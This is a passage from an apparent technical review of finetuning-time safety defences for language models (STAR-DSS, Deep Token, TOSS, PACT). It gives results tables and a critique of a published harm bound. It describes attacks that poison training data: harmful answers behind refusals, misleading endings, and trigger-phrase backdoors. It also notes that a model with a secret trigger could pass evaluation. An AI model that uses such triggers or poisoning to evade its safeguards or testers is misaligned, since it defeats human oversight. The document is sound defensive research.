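| 0.5 | 36.39 | 46.62 | 58.97 | 85.45 | 95.00 |
| 1 | 35.33 | 46.28 | 58.20 | 83.94 | 94.04 |
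| 2 | 35.86 | 46.16 | 57.42 | 71.21 | 82.12 |

The model learned mathematics about equally well at every setting. This makes sense because GSM8K responses score near 1. At a score of 0.99, even λ = 2 puts a weight of only 0.02 on the KL penalty.

The safety scores are more surprising, because raising λ from 1 to 2 lowered them by about 12 points on both tests (42 more unsafe answers out of 330 on HEx-PHI and 62 more out of 520 on AdvBench). A stronger pull towards a safe model should make the result safer, or at least no less safe. Peng and colleagues write in the caption to these results that overly strong regularisation degrades both safety and accuracy, but they don't explain why it would degrade safety.

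Part of the explanation may be that the best settings made the model safer than it was before finetuning. With λ = 0.5, it gained ten points on HEx-PHI and five on AdvBench. The KL penalty can't cause this improvement, since it only pulls the model towards the original. A higher λ would keep the model closer to the original and so remove some of the improvement.

But at λ = 2 the model was also less safe than the original, by about four points on HEx-PHI and eight on AdvBench. The large KL penalty on harmful chunks may have conflicted with the imitation loss and made training unstable, especially with small batches. The difference is too large to come from random variation in individual test answers, but it could come from chance variation between training runs. The paper gives only one result per setting, so the size of that variation is unknown.

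Two of the paper's experiments on harmful responses with a misleading close also used different values of λ. The chunk-size test used λ = 1 and gave safety scores of 70.60 and 82.88 at M = 5. The main experiment used the standard λ of 0.5 and gave 70.91 and 84.62. The exact value of λ therefore seems to matter little between 0.25 and 1.

The λ = 0.5 row is also the main result that Peng and colleagues report for this file, so they chose the setting on the same tests they used to evaluate it. This gives the result only a small advantage, because the neighbouring settings came within about three points on safety. A provider using a different model or guardrail would still need to test λ again, and a higher value isn't necessarily safer.

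### The published bound on harm

Peng and colleagues also offer a theoretical guarantee. They define the harm of a model as the probability that its response to a random prompt is harmful. Their theorem gives the finetuned model this upper limit:

Harm(finetuned) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(2ε) + δ

The first term is the reference model's harm. In the second term, ε is the KL divergence between the two models' distributions over whole responses, averaged over prompts. The third term, δ, is the guardrail's worst-case miss rate, meaning the highest probability that it gives a harmful chunk a score above a fixed threshold. If the reference model answers 5% of requests harmfully, ε is 0.005 and δ is 3%, the limit is 5% + 10% + 3% = 18%.

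The proof combines several smaller results, or lemmas. Lemma 1 splits the divergence over a whole response into a sum of divergences at individual tokens. Lemma 2 is supposed to show that a low training loss keeps this sum small.

Lemma 3 applies Pinsker's inequality, a standard result in information theory. By this inequality, the probability of any event differs by at most √(ε/2) between two distributions with a KL divergence of ε. Here the event is a harmful response. Lemma 4 averages the bound over prompts and loosens it to √(2ε), which is twice as large. Peng and colleagues say they prefer the looser version for tidiness. Lemma 5 covers harmful responses in which the guardrail misses every harmful chunk.

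The last step of the proof divides harmful responses into those with at least one chunk below the threshold and those with none. Lemma 4 limits the first group, and Lemma 5 limits the second.

### Weaknesses in the proof

The objections that follow come from a direct reading of the proof in the paper's appendix, and not from a published critique.

Lemma 4 already limits the harm of the finetuned model on all responses:

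Harm(finetuned) ≤ Harm(reference) + √(2ε)

Adding δ to the right-hand side only weakens this limit. The theorem is still true, but the guardrail does not directly tighten the limit, because for a given ε the limit without δ is the same whether the guardrail is perfect or useless.

The appendix is also inconsistent about where each lemma applies. A remark after Lemma 4 restricts it to chunks that score above the threshold and assigns the rest to the guardrail's miss rate. The final proof does the reverse. The inconsistency doesn't make the theorem false, because Lemma 4 holds for every response, but it suggests the division into two groups serves no real purpose.

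Peng and colleagues also state that δ shrinks as the chunks get smaller, but they don't derive this. Smaller chunks might be harder to judge, like the innocent-looking first words of the break-in passage, and a worst-case rate includes such chunks.

The limit also stops being useful at quite small divergences. At ε = 0.5, the term √(2ε) equals 1, so the limit on the probability of harm is already 100% or more. Llama-3.2-1B reaches this point at a smaller divergence. The original model answered about 25% of HEx-PHI requests unsafely, so the limit passes 100% at an ε of about 0.28.

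Since ε is a sum over all the tokens in a response, ordinary finetuning can easily exceed these values. In the three-word example, moving "Sorry" from 0.80 to 0.75 and "Sure" from 0.10 to 0.15 gives a divergence of about 0.012. Around 40 tokens with shifts of this size would bring ε to 0.5. To guarantee that harm rises by no more than ten percentage points, a provider would need an ε of 0.005, or 0.000025 per token in a 200-token response.

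A more serious problem is that the STAR-DSS loss doesn't control ε. Lemma 2 gives this limit:

ε ≤ average loss / (λ × the smallest value of 1 − V)

When any chunk has a score near 1, the denominator is close to 0 and the limit on ε becomes very large. In the three-chunk example, the loss is 19.36 and the highest score is 0.95, so the limit is 19.36 / (0.5 × 0.05), or about 774. Harmless training text should have scores even closer to 1. The loss can't guarantee a small divergence because it puts no KL penalty on safe text, which is also what lets a customer's model learn from that text.

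Lemma 2 also equates two different quantities. The training loss measures KL divergence on the customer's prompts and responses. The ε in the theorem concerns responses the finetuned model writes itself, to prompts from the distribution on which harm is measured. A model could match the reference model on every unsafe token in the training file and still behave differently after an opening that never appears there. If most of the file is about mathematics, low divergence on it is weak evidence of how the model will respond to a request for malware.

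The guarantee in Lemma 4 applies to any finetuned model with a small ε, including one trained with Deep Token or with no defence at all. So although Peng and colleagues list it as an advantage of STAR-DSS over Deep Token, the case for STAR-DSS has to rest on experiments.

### What a provider can still use

Lemma 4 is still useful for testing a finished model. The provider can collect harmful requests and let the finetuned model answer them. For each token in an answer, the provider divides the token's probability under the finetuned model by its probability under the reference model, then takes the logarithm. Summing these logarithms within each answer and averaging the sums over many answers estimates ε on the model's own output, so this test avoids the two problems with Lemma 2.

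The provider should also use the tighter version from Lemma 3, √(ε/2). To limit the increase in harm to ten points, it allows an ε of 0.02, four times as much as the published version. In the three-word example, finetuning that raised "Sure" from 0.10 to 0.60 increased the chance of a harmful answer by 44 points, from about 13% to 57%. If the two models differ only in that first word, ε is 0.78. The tighter version then limits the increase to 62 points, which is loose but still meaningful. The published version gives a limit of 125 points, which is larger than any possible increase.

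A low ε on such a test is good evidence that the model is still about as safe as the reference model on similar requests. A high ε doesn't show that the model has become harmful, because the model might only have learned to refuse in the customer's house style. To find out, the provider would have to read the answers or have a judge model rate them. The test also covers only the kinds of request the provider thought to include, so a model that answers harmfully after a secret trigger phrase could pass it.

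## How well guardrail-weighted training works in tests

How much STAR-DSS helps depends on what the customer uploads and on whether the provider has trusted safe data to add, which pairs harmful requests with safe answers. *Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* covers four situations: a malicious or a careless customer, with or without safe data. In each, Peng and colleagues finetuned Llama-3.2-1B and used Granite Guardian-3.1-2B as the guardrail.

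The malicious customer uploads only PureBad. The careless customer uploads GSM8K mixed with PureBad examples, which make up 5% of the file in the test without safe data and 10% in the test with safe data.

### Four situations a provider may face

The table compares STAR-DSS with plain finetuning, whole-response filtering, Deep Token (which protects only the first five tokens) and LISA. When the provider has safe data, plain finetuning trains on it too. LISA can't run without safe data because it alternates between training on that data and on the customer's file. It also penalises large changes to the model. Each cell gives the safety scores on HEx-PHI and AdvBench, in that order.

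| Method | Malicious, no safe data | Careless, no safe data | Malicious, with safe data | Careless, with safe data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 4.85 / 3.27 | 5.15 / 4.23 | 46.36 / 68.65 | 73.94 / 89.50 |
| Whole-response filtering | 56.36 / 79.23 | 41.82 / 55.19 | 91.52 / 99.23 | 83.33 / 94.23 |
| Deep Token | 35.76 / 51.54 | 3.03 / 0.96 | 83.94 / 98.85 | 44.55 / 77.50 |
| LISA | – | – | 69.39 / 87.12 | 83.94 / 96.54 |
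| STAR-DSS | 72.12 / 89.42 | 85.45 / 95.00 | 93.03 / 99.62 | 86.06 / 97.50 |

STAR-DSS produced the safest model every time, but its lead over filtering varied. With a careless customer and no safe data, it was about 40 points ahead on both tests. With a malicious customer and safe data, it was ahead by 1.51 points on HEx-PHI and 0.39 on AdvBench, a difference of five answers out of 330 and two out of 520.

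This is probably because a filter removes the harmful requests along with the harmful answers. The careless customer's filtered file contains almost nothing but maths problems, so the model gets no practice in refusing, and a few missed harmful examples can do a lot of damage. STAR-DSS keeps the harmful examples and, wherever the score is low, pulls the model towards the original model's prediction. At the start of an answer to a harmful request, that prediction is usually a refusal, so the customer's harmful examples help to preserve the refusals they would otherwise have removed. Safe data also helps to preserve refusals, which would explain why filtering does nearly as well once the provider has some.

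If this is right, scoring responses in parts contributes little to the 40-point lead. Every response in the careless customer's file is either harmful or harmless as a whole, so one accurate weight per response should do nearly as well. Peng and colleagues don't test this. Comparing STAR-DSS with a version that gives each response a single score and keeps the same KL penalty would separate the benefit of the penalty from the benefit of token-level weighting.

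### The 20.41% figure

Peng and colleagues write that STAR-DSS outperforms filtering by 20.41% in the worst case, where the customer is malicious and there is no safe data. This is the average of two relative gains. STAR-DSS scored 72.12 on HEx-PHI, 27.96% higher than filtering's 56.36, and 89.42 on AdvBench, 12.86% higher than filtering's 79.23. In percentage points, the gains are 15.76 and 10.19.

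A provider given an entirely harmful file can simply decline to train on it. The untouched model scores 75.45 on HEx-PHI and 90.19 on AdvBench, so declining is at least as safe as running STAR-DSS. It also avoids the cost of training, and the file contains no legitimate task for the model to learn. STAR-DSS is more useful when a file is mostly good, because the provider then has a reason to train on it.

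### What trusted safe data adds

Peng and colleagues tested several methods on the malicious file both with and without safe data, and the safe data improved all of them. On AdvBench, plain finetuning rose from 3.27 to 68.65, filtering from 79.23 to 99.23, and Deep Token from 51.54 to 98.85. STAR-DSS had less room to improve and rose from 89.42 to 99.62.

Safe data and STAR-DSS are substitutes to some extent. Against a careless customer, filtering with safe data scored 83.33 and 94.23, while STAR-DSS without safe data scored 85.45 and 95.00. The comparison is slightly unfair to filtering, because its file had twice the share of harmful examples. But against a malicious customer, filtering with safe data was far safer than STAR-DSS without it. A provider that already has good safe data and a filter would gain about three points from STAR-DSS on a careless customer's file, but would have to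 run the guardrail every five tokens and compute the reference model's predictions.

In another experiment, Peng and colleagues varied the share of harmful examples from 0% to 100%. From 0% to 80%, the STAR-DSS model's scores stayed between 92.42 and 93.94 on HEx-PHI and between 98.46 and 99.62 on AdvBench. At 100%, they dropped to 72.12 on HEx-PHI and 89.42 on AdvBench. Safe data also explains this drop, since there was none at 100%.

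The scores drop at 100% harmful data, when there are apparently no safe examples left, so the results don't establish that the method works until a file is almost entirely harmful. The 80% result is identical, on both safety tests and both capability tests, to the result for a malicious customer with safe data, and the 100% result is identical to the one without safe data. Safe examples apparently make up the rest of the data in every row below 100%. At 0%, where the data was apparently all safe, the scores were 93.94 and 99.62. They barely changed when harmful examples outnumbered safe ones four to one, which is a good result for STAR-DSS, but the high scores come from the safe examples.

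### Whether the model still learns the customer's task

For the careless customer, Peng and colleagues also measured the share of GSM8K test problems that each model answered correctly.

| Method | No safe data | With safe data |
|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 32.98 | 34.95 |
| Whole-response filtering | 34.65 | 35.56 |
| Deep Token | 12.36 | 7.96 |
| LISA | – | 16.68 |
| STAR-DSS | 36.39 | 35.10 |

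LISA nearly matched STAR-DSS on safety, but the model trained with it answered less than half as many problems correctly. LISA's penalty on large changes applies to everything the model learns, including maths. STAR-DSS applies its penalty mainly to text that the guardrail rates as unsafe. Its accuracy was similar to that of filtering and plain finetuning.

These comparisons don't include the model's maths score before finetuning, so they don't show how much any of the models learned. They also don't show whether STAR-DSS beat plain finetuning without safe data because it taught the model more or because it changed the model less.

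### Other models and harmful datasets

Peng and colleagues repeated the worst-case test on five more models. They report that STAR-DSS brought safety back close to the original level on all six. For the three Llama models, the scores are:

| Model | HEx-PHI, original | HEx-PHI, STAR-DSS | AdvBench, original | AdvBench, STAR-DSS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B-Chat | 97.27 | 96.36 | 99.81 | 99.81 |
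| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 61.82 | 80.00 | 73.65 | 86.15 |
| Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct | 75.45 | 72.12 | 90.19 | 89.42 |

STAR-DSS also outscored Deep Token on Llama-2, but by much less than on Llama-3.2-1B. Deep Token ran with settings chosen for Llama-2 and scored 86.67 and 95.38.

Llama-3.1-8B's result is harder to explain. The model gave 60 more safe answers on HEx-PHI after training only on harmful examples. The KL penalty can't explain this gain, because it can only pull a model back to where it started. Some PureBad responses may contain cautious passages that score well, so the model learns mostly from those. Or the model's answers may have become less coherent, and the judge counted them as safe. Capability scores would help decide between these explanations, but the six-model comparison covers only safety.

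Changing the harmful dataset made little difference. On Llama-3.2-1B, STAR-DSS scored 75.45 and 95.96 after training on BeaverTails, and 75.15 and 88.46 after training on HH-RLHF. Plain finetuning on the same data gave scores between 5 and 33.

### Whether a better guardrail gives a safer model

Peng and colleagues' own results for four guardrails, again in the worst case, don't support their claim that the safety of a STAR-DSS model correlates with the guardrail's false negative rate. The second column gives the share of PureBad responses that each guardrail labels safe when it evaluates the whole response.

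| Guardrail | Harmful responses missed | HEx-PHI | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Granite Guardian-3.1-2B | 3% | 72.12 | 89.42 |
| Granite Guardian-3.1-8B | 3% | 72.12 | 85.58 |
| Llama Guard-3-1B | 15% | 69.09 | 87.88 |
| Llama Guard-3-8B | 18% | 75.45 | 90.19 |

Llama Guard-3-8B misses more harmful responses than the other guardrails, but training with it produced the safest model. That model's two safety scores exactly match those of the untouched model. This may be a coincidence, since their MMLU and ARC-Challenge scores differ slightly.

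The paper also claims that filtering loses 22.88% under a higher miss rate while STAR-DSS loses only 3.84%. Both figures are percentage points on AdvBench, but they come from different guardrail changes. Filtering lost 22.88 points when Llama Guard-3-8B replaced Granite Guardian-3.1-2B, while the same replacement raised the STAR-DSS score by 0.77 points. The 3.84-point loss matches a switch between the two Granite guardrails, which both have a 3% miss rate.

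The corrected comparison favours STAR-DSS more than the published one does. The choice of guardrail greatly affects filtering but hardly affects STAR-DSS on this dataset. One reason may be that the miss rate is based on final verdicts on whole responses, whereas STAR-DSS uses the probability at every chunk. A guardrail that finally classifies a response as safe may still have given most of the response's chunks low scores. A provider therefore can't rank guardrails for STAR-DSS by their miss rates and would have to finetune a model with each one to compare them.

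### Attacks on the training data

Peng and colleagues also altered the harmful training examples in three ways. They put a refusal in front of each harmful answer, added a misleading reassurance after it, or tied the harmful answers to a nonsense trigger phrase in the prompt. The training file for the trigger attack also contained refusals of harmful requests that lacked the phrase.

| Attack | Plain finetuning | Other defence | STAR-DSS |
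|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal in front | 4.55 / 3.65 | Deep Token: 5.76 / 0.96 | 78.18 / 91.92 |
| Reassurance at the end | 3.63 / 1.35 | Filtering: 3.63 / 14.81 | 70.91 / 84.62 |
| Trigger phrase | 30.91 / 38.08 | None tested | 89.70 / 98.85 |

When harmful training answers begin with a refusal, plain finetuning teaches the model to refuse and then answer anyway. Deep Token fails because it protects only the first five tokens, and the refusal is longer than that. The survey *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) also concludes that constraining the opening tokens is not enough to protect against harmful training examples.

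The attack seems to have helped STAR-DSS, which scored higher here than on unaltered PureBad (72.12 and 89.42). The guardrail gives the refusal a high score and the harmful answer a low one, so the model learns mainly to imitate the refusal, which in effect is safe data supplied by the attacker.

The misleading ending did slightly more harm. STAR-DSS lost 1.21 points on HEx-PHI and 4.80 on AdvBench compared with unaltered PureBad, but it still scored far higher than filtering. This lead is the paper's best evidence for scoring responses in parts, although the two methods also differ in that only STAR-DSS has the KL penalty.

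The score of 98.85 under the trigger attack is less impressive than it looks because the refusals in the file act as safe data, and STAR-DSS with safe data reached similar scores without any trigger. No other defence was tested against this attack, so it is unknown whether filtering would have done as well.

In the test with forced openings such as "Sure, here is", STAR-DSS raised the share of safe answers from 13.27% to 44.42%, so the finetuned model still gave harmful answers more than half the time. This test used the model from the careless-customer test with safe data. Peng and colleagues don't report results for plain finetuning on the same data, so much of the improvement may come from the safe data.

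### Gaps in the original experiments

The models in these experiments have between one and eight billion parameters, and most of the detailed comparisons use the one-billion model. Safety training may be easier or harder to preserve in larger models. The tables also show only one run per setting, so small differences, such as those between the four guardrails, could be due to chance.

GPT-4o judged every safety test, and no experiment measured how often the finetuned models refuse harmless requests. The missing measurement matters most for the models trained with safe data, which refuse or deflect almost everything in AdvBench. A model that refused any question containing the word "kill" would score well on safety, and it could keep its scores on MMLU and GSM8K, whose questions rarely sound dangerous. But it would also refuse to tell a programmer how to kill a process.

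Token-level weighting is also meant to let a model learn the good part of a mixed response, like the sound advice in the IT company's support answer. None of the experiments measures this. In the altered examples, the harmless text is a refusal or a misleading reassurance, and no customer would want a model to learn either for its own sake. The experiments show that STAR-DSS can keep harmful text from doing much damage, but not that it lets a model learn useful text that a filter would discard.

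### Tests by other researchers

Peng and colleagues have published their code, but as of October 2026 no one appears to have published a rerun of their experiments. Two other papers compare their own defences with STAR-DSS, with mixed results. Both teams have an interest in their own method winning, and they probably tuned STAR-DSS less carefully than that method. The same caution applies to the baselines in the original paper.

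In *SLDR*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) finetuned Llama-3.1-8B on 1,000 examples, mostly from SST2, a set of sentences from film reviews that the model labels positive or negative. They varied the share of harmful examples from 0% to 20%. The harmful score is the percentage of the model's answers to BeaverTails requests that Llama Guard-3-8B labels unsafe, so lower is better. The table gives averages over the five shares, except for the untouched model. BDS is a defence that uses safe data to learn one weight for each whole example, and SLDR repairs the model after finetuning.

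| Method | Harmful score | Accuracy on film reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Untouched model | 1.50 | 70.64 |
| Plain finetuning | 11.54 | 92.39 |
| LISA | 1.70 | 74.17 |
| BDS | 1.68 | 91.79 |
| STAR-DSS | 1.52 | 85.48 |
| SLDR | 0.08 | 92.32 |

STAR-DSS kept the model as safe as it was before finetuning, which supports the safety claim. Its harmful score stayed between 1.20 and 1.70 at every share of harmful data tested. But the model gained only about two thirds as much accuracy as it did from plain finetuning, while BDS kept nearly all of the gain. Across four repeated runs of BDS, the standard deviation was 0.36 points for the harmful score and 0.50 for accuracy. If STAR-DSS varies by a similar amount, random variation explains the difference in safety between the two methods but not the difference in accuracy.

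The accuracy loss is strange because it also occurs without any harmful data. On a clean file, STAR-DSS reached 84.75% accuracy and plain finetuning reached 92.43%. Harmless text should score near 1, which would make the two methods almost identical. Perhaps the guardrail gave these very short answers much lower scores. A one-word label fits in a single chunk, so one low score would affect the whole example. This is hard to check because Zhang and colleagues don't name the guardrail in their description of the baseline.

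The results on other tasks fit the same explanation. With 10% harmful data, STAR-DSS lost 10.9 points of accuracy on sorting news articles by topic, another task with very short answers. It lost less than a point on open-ended instructions and beat plain finetuning by 1.6 points on GSM8K, where the answers are longer.

Results also varied between models. On Qwen2.5-7B, STAR-DSS lowered accuracy on the film reviews by only 1.5 points. On Mistral-7B, it lowered the harmful score from 49.40 to 7.40, but accuracy fell from 95.18% to 60.78%, on a task where guessing would give about 50%. BDS had a harmful score of 8.60 on the same model and kept 94.38% accuracy. Since every harmful example in these files is harmful as a whole, a method that weights whole examples has no disadvantage.

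The absolute numbers are not comparable with those of Peng and colleagues because the two papers used different test requests and judges. Even before finetuning, Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 1.5% of requests in one paper and 38% in the other.

*Optimus* (2025) reports a much worse result. The paper is about keeping a chatbot from learning toxic language from untrusted conversations, rather than preserving existing safety training. On a specialised set of toxic conversations, a Llama-2 chatbot gave toxic replies 59.6% of the time after plain finetuning, compared with 13.1% when the training data had not been poisoned. STAR-DSS, with the recommended chunk size and λ, reduced the rate only from 59.6% to 54.3%, while the paper's own method reduced it to below 10%.

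*Optimus* attributes this result mostly to the guardrail, a Llama model that had trouble scoring this kind of toxic text. STAR-DSS can't suppress what its guardrail doesn't recognise, and most guardrails learn to detect dangerous help rather than abusive conversation. Training was also unstable. One run failed to converge, and the successful run had a perplexity of about 229, compared with 5.83 after plain finetuning, so the chatbot had largely lost its ability to write normal text. The paper suggests that the changing token weights and the KL penalty worked against each other, but it doesn't test this. With so few runs, the 54.3% is weak evidence about how STAR-DSS usually performs on toxic language. Still, the failed run suggests that the published settings may not work for a new model and a new kind of harm.

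## Finding risky tokens without a guardrail model

A guardrail model can only protect against harm it recognises, and the test on toxic conversations in the previous section suggests how badly training can go when it misses harm. Without a guardrail, a provider can identify risky tokens using each token's position in the response, how well two specially trained models predict it, or the words a model uses to refuse.

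### Holding the first five tokens in place

If most of a model's safety lies in how it opens an answer, the provider can protect the opening without judging the text at all. Qi and colleagues do this with the loss that Peng and colleagues call Deep Token. For one response, it is:

L = Σ_t −(2 / β_t) × log σ(β_t × log(π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t)))

Here π(y_t) is the probability that the model being trained assigns to the token at position t in the data, π_ref(y_t) is the reference model's probability for the same token, and σ is the sigmoid function from the first section. The constant β_t (beta) sets how strongly the loss keeps the model close to the reference model at position t.

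The effect is easier to see in the updates than in the loss itself. Each token gets the same update as in plain finetuning, multiplied by a weight:

w_t = 2 × σ(β_t × log(π_ref(y_t) / π(y_t))) = 2 / (1 + (π(y_t) / π_ref(y_t))^β_t)

At the start of training the two models are identical, so every weight is 1. A token's weight shrinks as finetuning raises its probability above the reference model's. If the probability has risen from 1% to 10%, the weight is 2 / (1 + 100), or about 0.02, with β = 2, and about 0.89 with β = 0.1. If the probability has fallen below the reference model's, the weight rises above 1, to at most 2, and training raises the probability back up faster.

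Qi and colleagues set β to 0.5 for the first token, 2 for the second through fifth, and 0.1 for the rest. The first token is therefore freer to change than the next four, and in the example it would keep 48% of its pull.

*Shape it Up! Restoring LLM Safety during Finetuning* loosely describes this method as handcrafted KL penalties on the first five tokens. The loss has no separate KL term, although Qi and colleagues derive it from a reinforcement learning objective that has one. A KL penalty can push a token's probability back down, while this loss only weakens the upward push. In the three-word example, once "Sure" has risen from 0.10 to 0.60, the constrained loss with β = 2 reduces the upward push from 0.40 to 0.02, whereas STAR-DSS with a score of 0.10 would lower the word's probability.

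A push that weak was enough in Qi and colleagues' tests. The table gives their results for Llama-2-7B-Chat, averaged over three runs. "Harmful answers" is the share of the model's answers to HEx-PHI prompts that were harmful, and the task score measures how well the model learned the harmless task.

| Finetuning data | Harmful answers, plain | Harmful answers, constrained | Task score, plain | Task score, constrained |
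|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 harmful examples | 88.9% | 4.6% | – | – |
| Examples that teach total obedience | 79.5% | 8.1% | – | – |
| Harmful answers tied to a trigger, tested with it | 90.9% | 10.9% | – | – |
| SAMSum | 23.4% | 3.2% | 51.7 | 50.1 |
| Database queries | 15.4% | 3.2% | 99.1 | 98.5 |
| GSM8K | 3.3% | 2.0% | 41.7 | 37.4 |

However, protecting a fixed set of positions is easy to bypass. Peng and colleagues did so by putting a refusal before each harmful answer, so that the harmful text began after the fifth token, where β is only 0.1. At that setting, a token whose probability rises from 0.1% to 50% keeps about 70% of its original influence on the gradient, compared with less than 0.001% if β were 2. Raising β at every position would prevent this attack, but it would also stop the model from learning the customer's task.

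The constraint can already do that at the opening, since it treats harmless and harmful openings alike. The harm to finetuning should depend on how unusual the customer's openings are for the model. If the reference model gives a token a probability of 50%, that probability can at most double, so even with β = 2 the token keeps at least 40% of its usual influence on training. A token that starts at 1% has nearly stopped rising by the time it reaches 10%. If a file of maths solutions begins each answer in a style that the model rarely uses, the model can hardly learn that style, and the rest of each solution depends on the opening.

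This would explain why the effect on GSM8K accuracy varies so much. Llama-2 lost 4.3 points in the table above, but Gemma-1.1-7B lost nothing. *Few Tokens, Big Leverage* (Wang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports a more extreme case, in which Qwen2.5-7B was finetuned on GSM8K with 10% harmful data. It answered 56.56% of the maths questions correctly before finetuning, 81.65% after plain finetuning and 55.95% after finetuning with the position-based loss, so the position-based loss removed all of the improvement. With Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-9B, the same loss gave slightly better accuracy than plain finetuning.

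### Scoring tokens with two comparison models

To find risky tokens wherever they are, the scores have to depend on the text. Li and colleagues get them from two comparison models in a method called TOSS (token-level data selection for safe finetuning). They finetune one copy of the reference model on harmful requests with harmful answers, and another on good examples of ordinary tasks. Both then read the customer's file, and each token gets a score:

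score = loss under the useful model − loss under the harmful model = log(p_harmful / p_useful)

Suppose the harmful model gives a token a probability of 0.20 and the useful model gives it 0.01. The losses are 1.61 and 4.61, and the score is their difference, about 3.0. A technical term that both models give a probability of 0.01 scores 0. Taking the difference therefore keeps harmless text that is hard to predict from looking risky, which can happen when the score uses only one model's loss.

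Li and colleagues also split the score into two parts by comparing each model with the reference model. If the reference model gives the token a probability of 0.02, harmful training has made it ten times more likely, which contributes log 10, or 2.3. Useful training has halved its probability, which contributes log 2, or 0.7. The reference model's probability cancels out of the total, so the provider doesn't need to compute it.

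TOSS ranks all the tokens in the file together, gives the top 10% a weight of zero and trains normally on the rest. The joint ranking matters because some responses contain more risky tokens than others. For example, if one 100-token response has 20 risky tokens and another has none, masking 10% of each would leave ten risky tokens in the first and remove ten good ones from the second. With accurate scores, masking the top 10% overall removes exactly the 20 risky ones. When Li and colleagues tried ranking within each response, the finetuned model was substantially less safe. Under the joint ranking, they found that harmful responses lost a much larger share of their tokens than harmless ones, many of which lost almost none.

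Both comparison models were necessary. Scoring tokens with the harmful model alone made the finetuned model safer but much worse at the task, while scoring them with the useful model alone improved its task performance without making it safer.

Like the SEAL experiments, the main test used a file that mixed SlimOrca instructions with harmful conversations. The table gives each method's win rate against plain finetuning.

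| Method | HEx-PHI, Llama-3-8B | SlimOrca, Llama-3-8B | HEx-PHI, Llama-2-7B | SlimOrca, Llama-2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Masking random tokens | 65.03 | 47.97 | 49.16 | 52.74 |
| SEAL | 68.83 | 57.41 | 50.33 | 52.51 |
| TOSS | 87.54 | 68.37 | 69.90 | 57.29 |
| TOSS-Pro | 93.79 | 68.85 | 74.43 | 60.73 |

TOSS beat SEAL on both safety and task quality. In direct comparisons on HEx-PHI, the Llama-3 model trained with TOSS beat the one trained with SEAL 78.28% of the time. But masking random tokens had a 65.03% win rate on Llama-3, nearly as high as SEAL's, so a win rate in the sixties is weak evidence that a method finds the right text.

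The file also suited TOSS. The harmful model was trained on Anthropic's red-teaming conversations, which were also the source of the file's harmful part, and the useful model was trained on OpenOrca, of which SlimOrca is a smaller version. A provider can't expect to have clean examples that match each new customer's task so closely. When Li and colleagues replaced SlimOrca with 45,000 maths problems but still took the harmful examples from the red-teaming set, TOSS still had a win rate of 93.18% on HEx-PHI, and the model's accuracy on GSM8K was 62.97%, compared with 58.59% after plain finetuning.

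### How much harm remains after TOSS

Win rates are only relative, so Li and colleagues also report two absolute measures on HEx-PHI. The attack success rate is the share of answers that contain no common refusal phrase, and the harmfulness score is a judge model's average rating from 1 to 5.

| Method | Attack success, Llama-3-8B | Harmfulness, Llama-3-8B | Attack success, Llama-2-7B | Harmfulness, Llama-2-7B |
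|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain finetuning | 86.96% | 4.18 | 87.57% | 2.74 |
| SEAL | 73.93% | 3.02 | 82.42% | 2.88 |
| TOSS | 54.54% | 2.72 | 58.78% | 2.43 |
| TOSS-Pro | 43.63% | 2.09 | 59.09% | 2.06 |

The attack success rates probably overstate the harm. In one published example, a user asks for addictive substances to put in food, and the TOSS model replies, as if to a small child, that this isn't a good idea and suggests colouring pictures instead. A search for refusal phrases could easily count that as a successful attack. But the judge's ratings indicate real harm, and in another example the TOSS model lists places to find violent material. A provider would be unlikely to release any of these models.

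In another test, Li and colleagues left privacy violations out of the harmful model's training data, then added harmful privacy examples to the customer's file. The TOSS model won 90.80% of comparisons on HEx-PHI, but its attack success rate was still 53.03%, down from 87.57% after plain finetuning, so a high win rate doesn't guarantee a low attack success rate. The drop suggests that the scores carry over to some extent to a kind of harm missing from the harmful model's training data. However, HEx-PHI covers many kinds of harm and the results aren't broken down by kind, so they don't show how the model handled privacy requests in particular.

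Some of the remaining harm may come from always masking 10% of tokens. Li and colleagues found that masking more tokens made the model safer, while task quality first improved and then declined. They also tested files in which 30%, 50% and 70% of the data was harmful. If harmful and harmless responses are equally long, masking 10% of the tokens in the 70% file removes at most a seventh of the harmful text. TOSS won 69% to 70% of HEx-PHI comparisons on each file, and SEAL won 60% to 65%. TOSS's lead over SEAL was much smaller than in the main test with Llama-3.

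TOSS masks 10% of tokens even when a file contains no openly harmful text. Li and colleagues combined SlimOrca with the obedience examples and with harmless examples known to weaken safety. The TOSS model's win rate on HEx-PHI was 55.75%, almost the same as SEAL's 55.57%. It did better on the task itself, with 60.57% against SEAL's 52.38%. Token scores therefore gave little extra protection against the loss of safety caused by harmless data, though some of the masked tokens evidently weren't worth learning.

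### Improving the harmful model

The quality of the scores depends heavily on the harmful model. Li and colleagues trained three versions of it from Llama-2-7B-Chat, each on a different number of harmful examples, and measured win rates on HEx-PHI.

| Harmful examples | TOSS | TOSS-Pro |
|---|---|---|
| 1,300 | 69.90 | 74.43 |
| 1,000 | 55.96 | 74.11 |
| 500 | 43.81 | 73.87 |

With only 500 examples, TOSS produced a model that lost to plain finetuning. TOSS-Pro corrects this by training the harmful model further on the customer's file:

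1. Score every token with the current harmful model.
2. Starting from the highest score, collect the responses that contain these tokens until there are enough of them.
3. Add these responses to the harmful training data and train the harmful model again.

After two rounds, the starting quality hardly mattered. On Llama-3-8B, the HEx-PHI win rate rose from 87.54% to 91.13% in the first round and to 93.79% in the second. When Li and colleagues added randomly chosen responses instead, the rate was 87.37%, so the gain came from the selection. Refining the useful model in the same way didn't help.

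TOSS-Pro had 22,000 harmful conversations to learn from in this file, but a careless customer's file might contain 50. The procedure would soon run out of harmful responses and start adding harmless ones. The harmful model would then learn to predict ordinary text from the customer's task, so TOSS would mask more of that text. Li and colleagues didn't test a file with so little harmful data, although it is probably the more common case for a provider.

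### Keeping the words of refusal available

The methods so far set how strongly a model learns each token in the customer's response. PACT (preserving safety alignment via constrained tokens), by Wang, Shi and colleagues, instead trains the model to imitate every token at full strength, including the harmful ones, and adds a penalty to keep certain "safety words" about as likely as they were before finetuning. These words are possible outputs of the model and needn't appear in the customer's data.

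In the three-word example, the model learns to imitate the "Sure" in the data. Plain finetuning would make "Sorry" less likely in the same step, and a penalty on safety words acts on that word.

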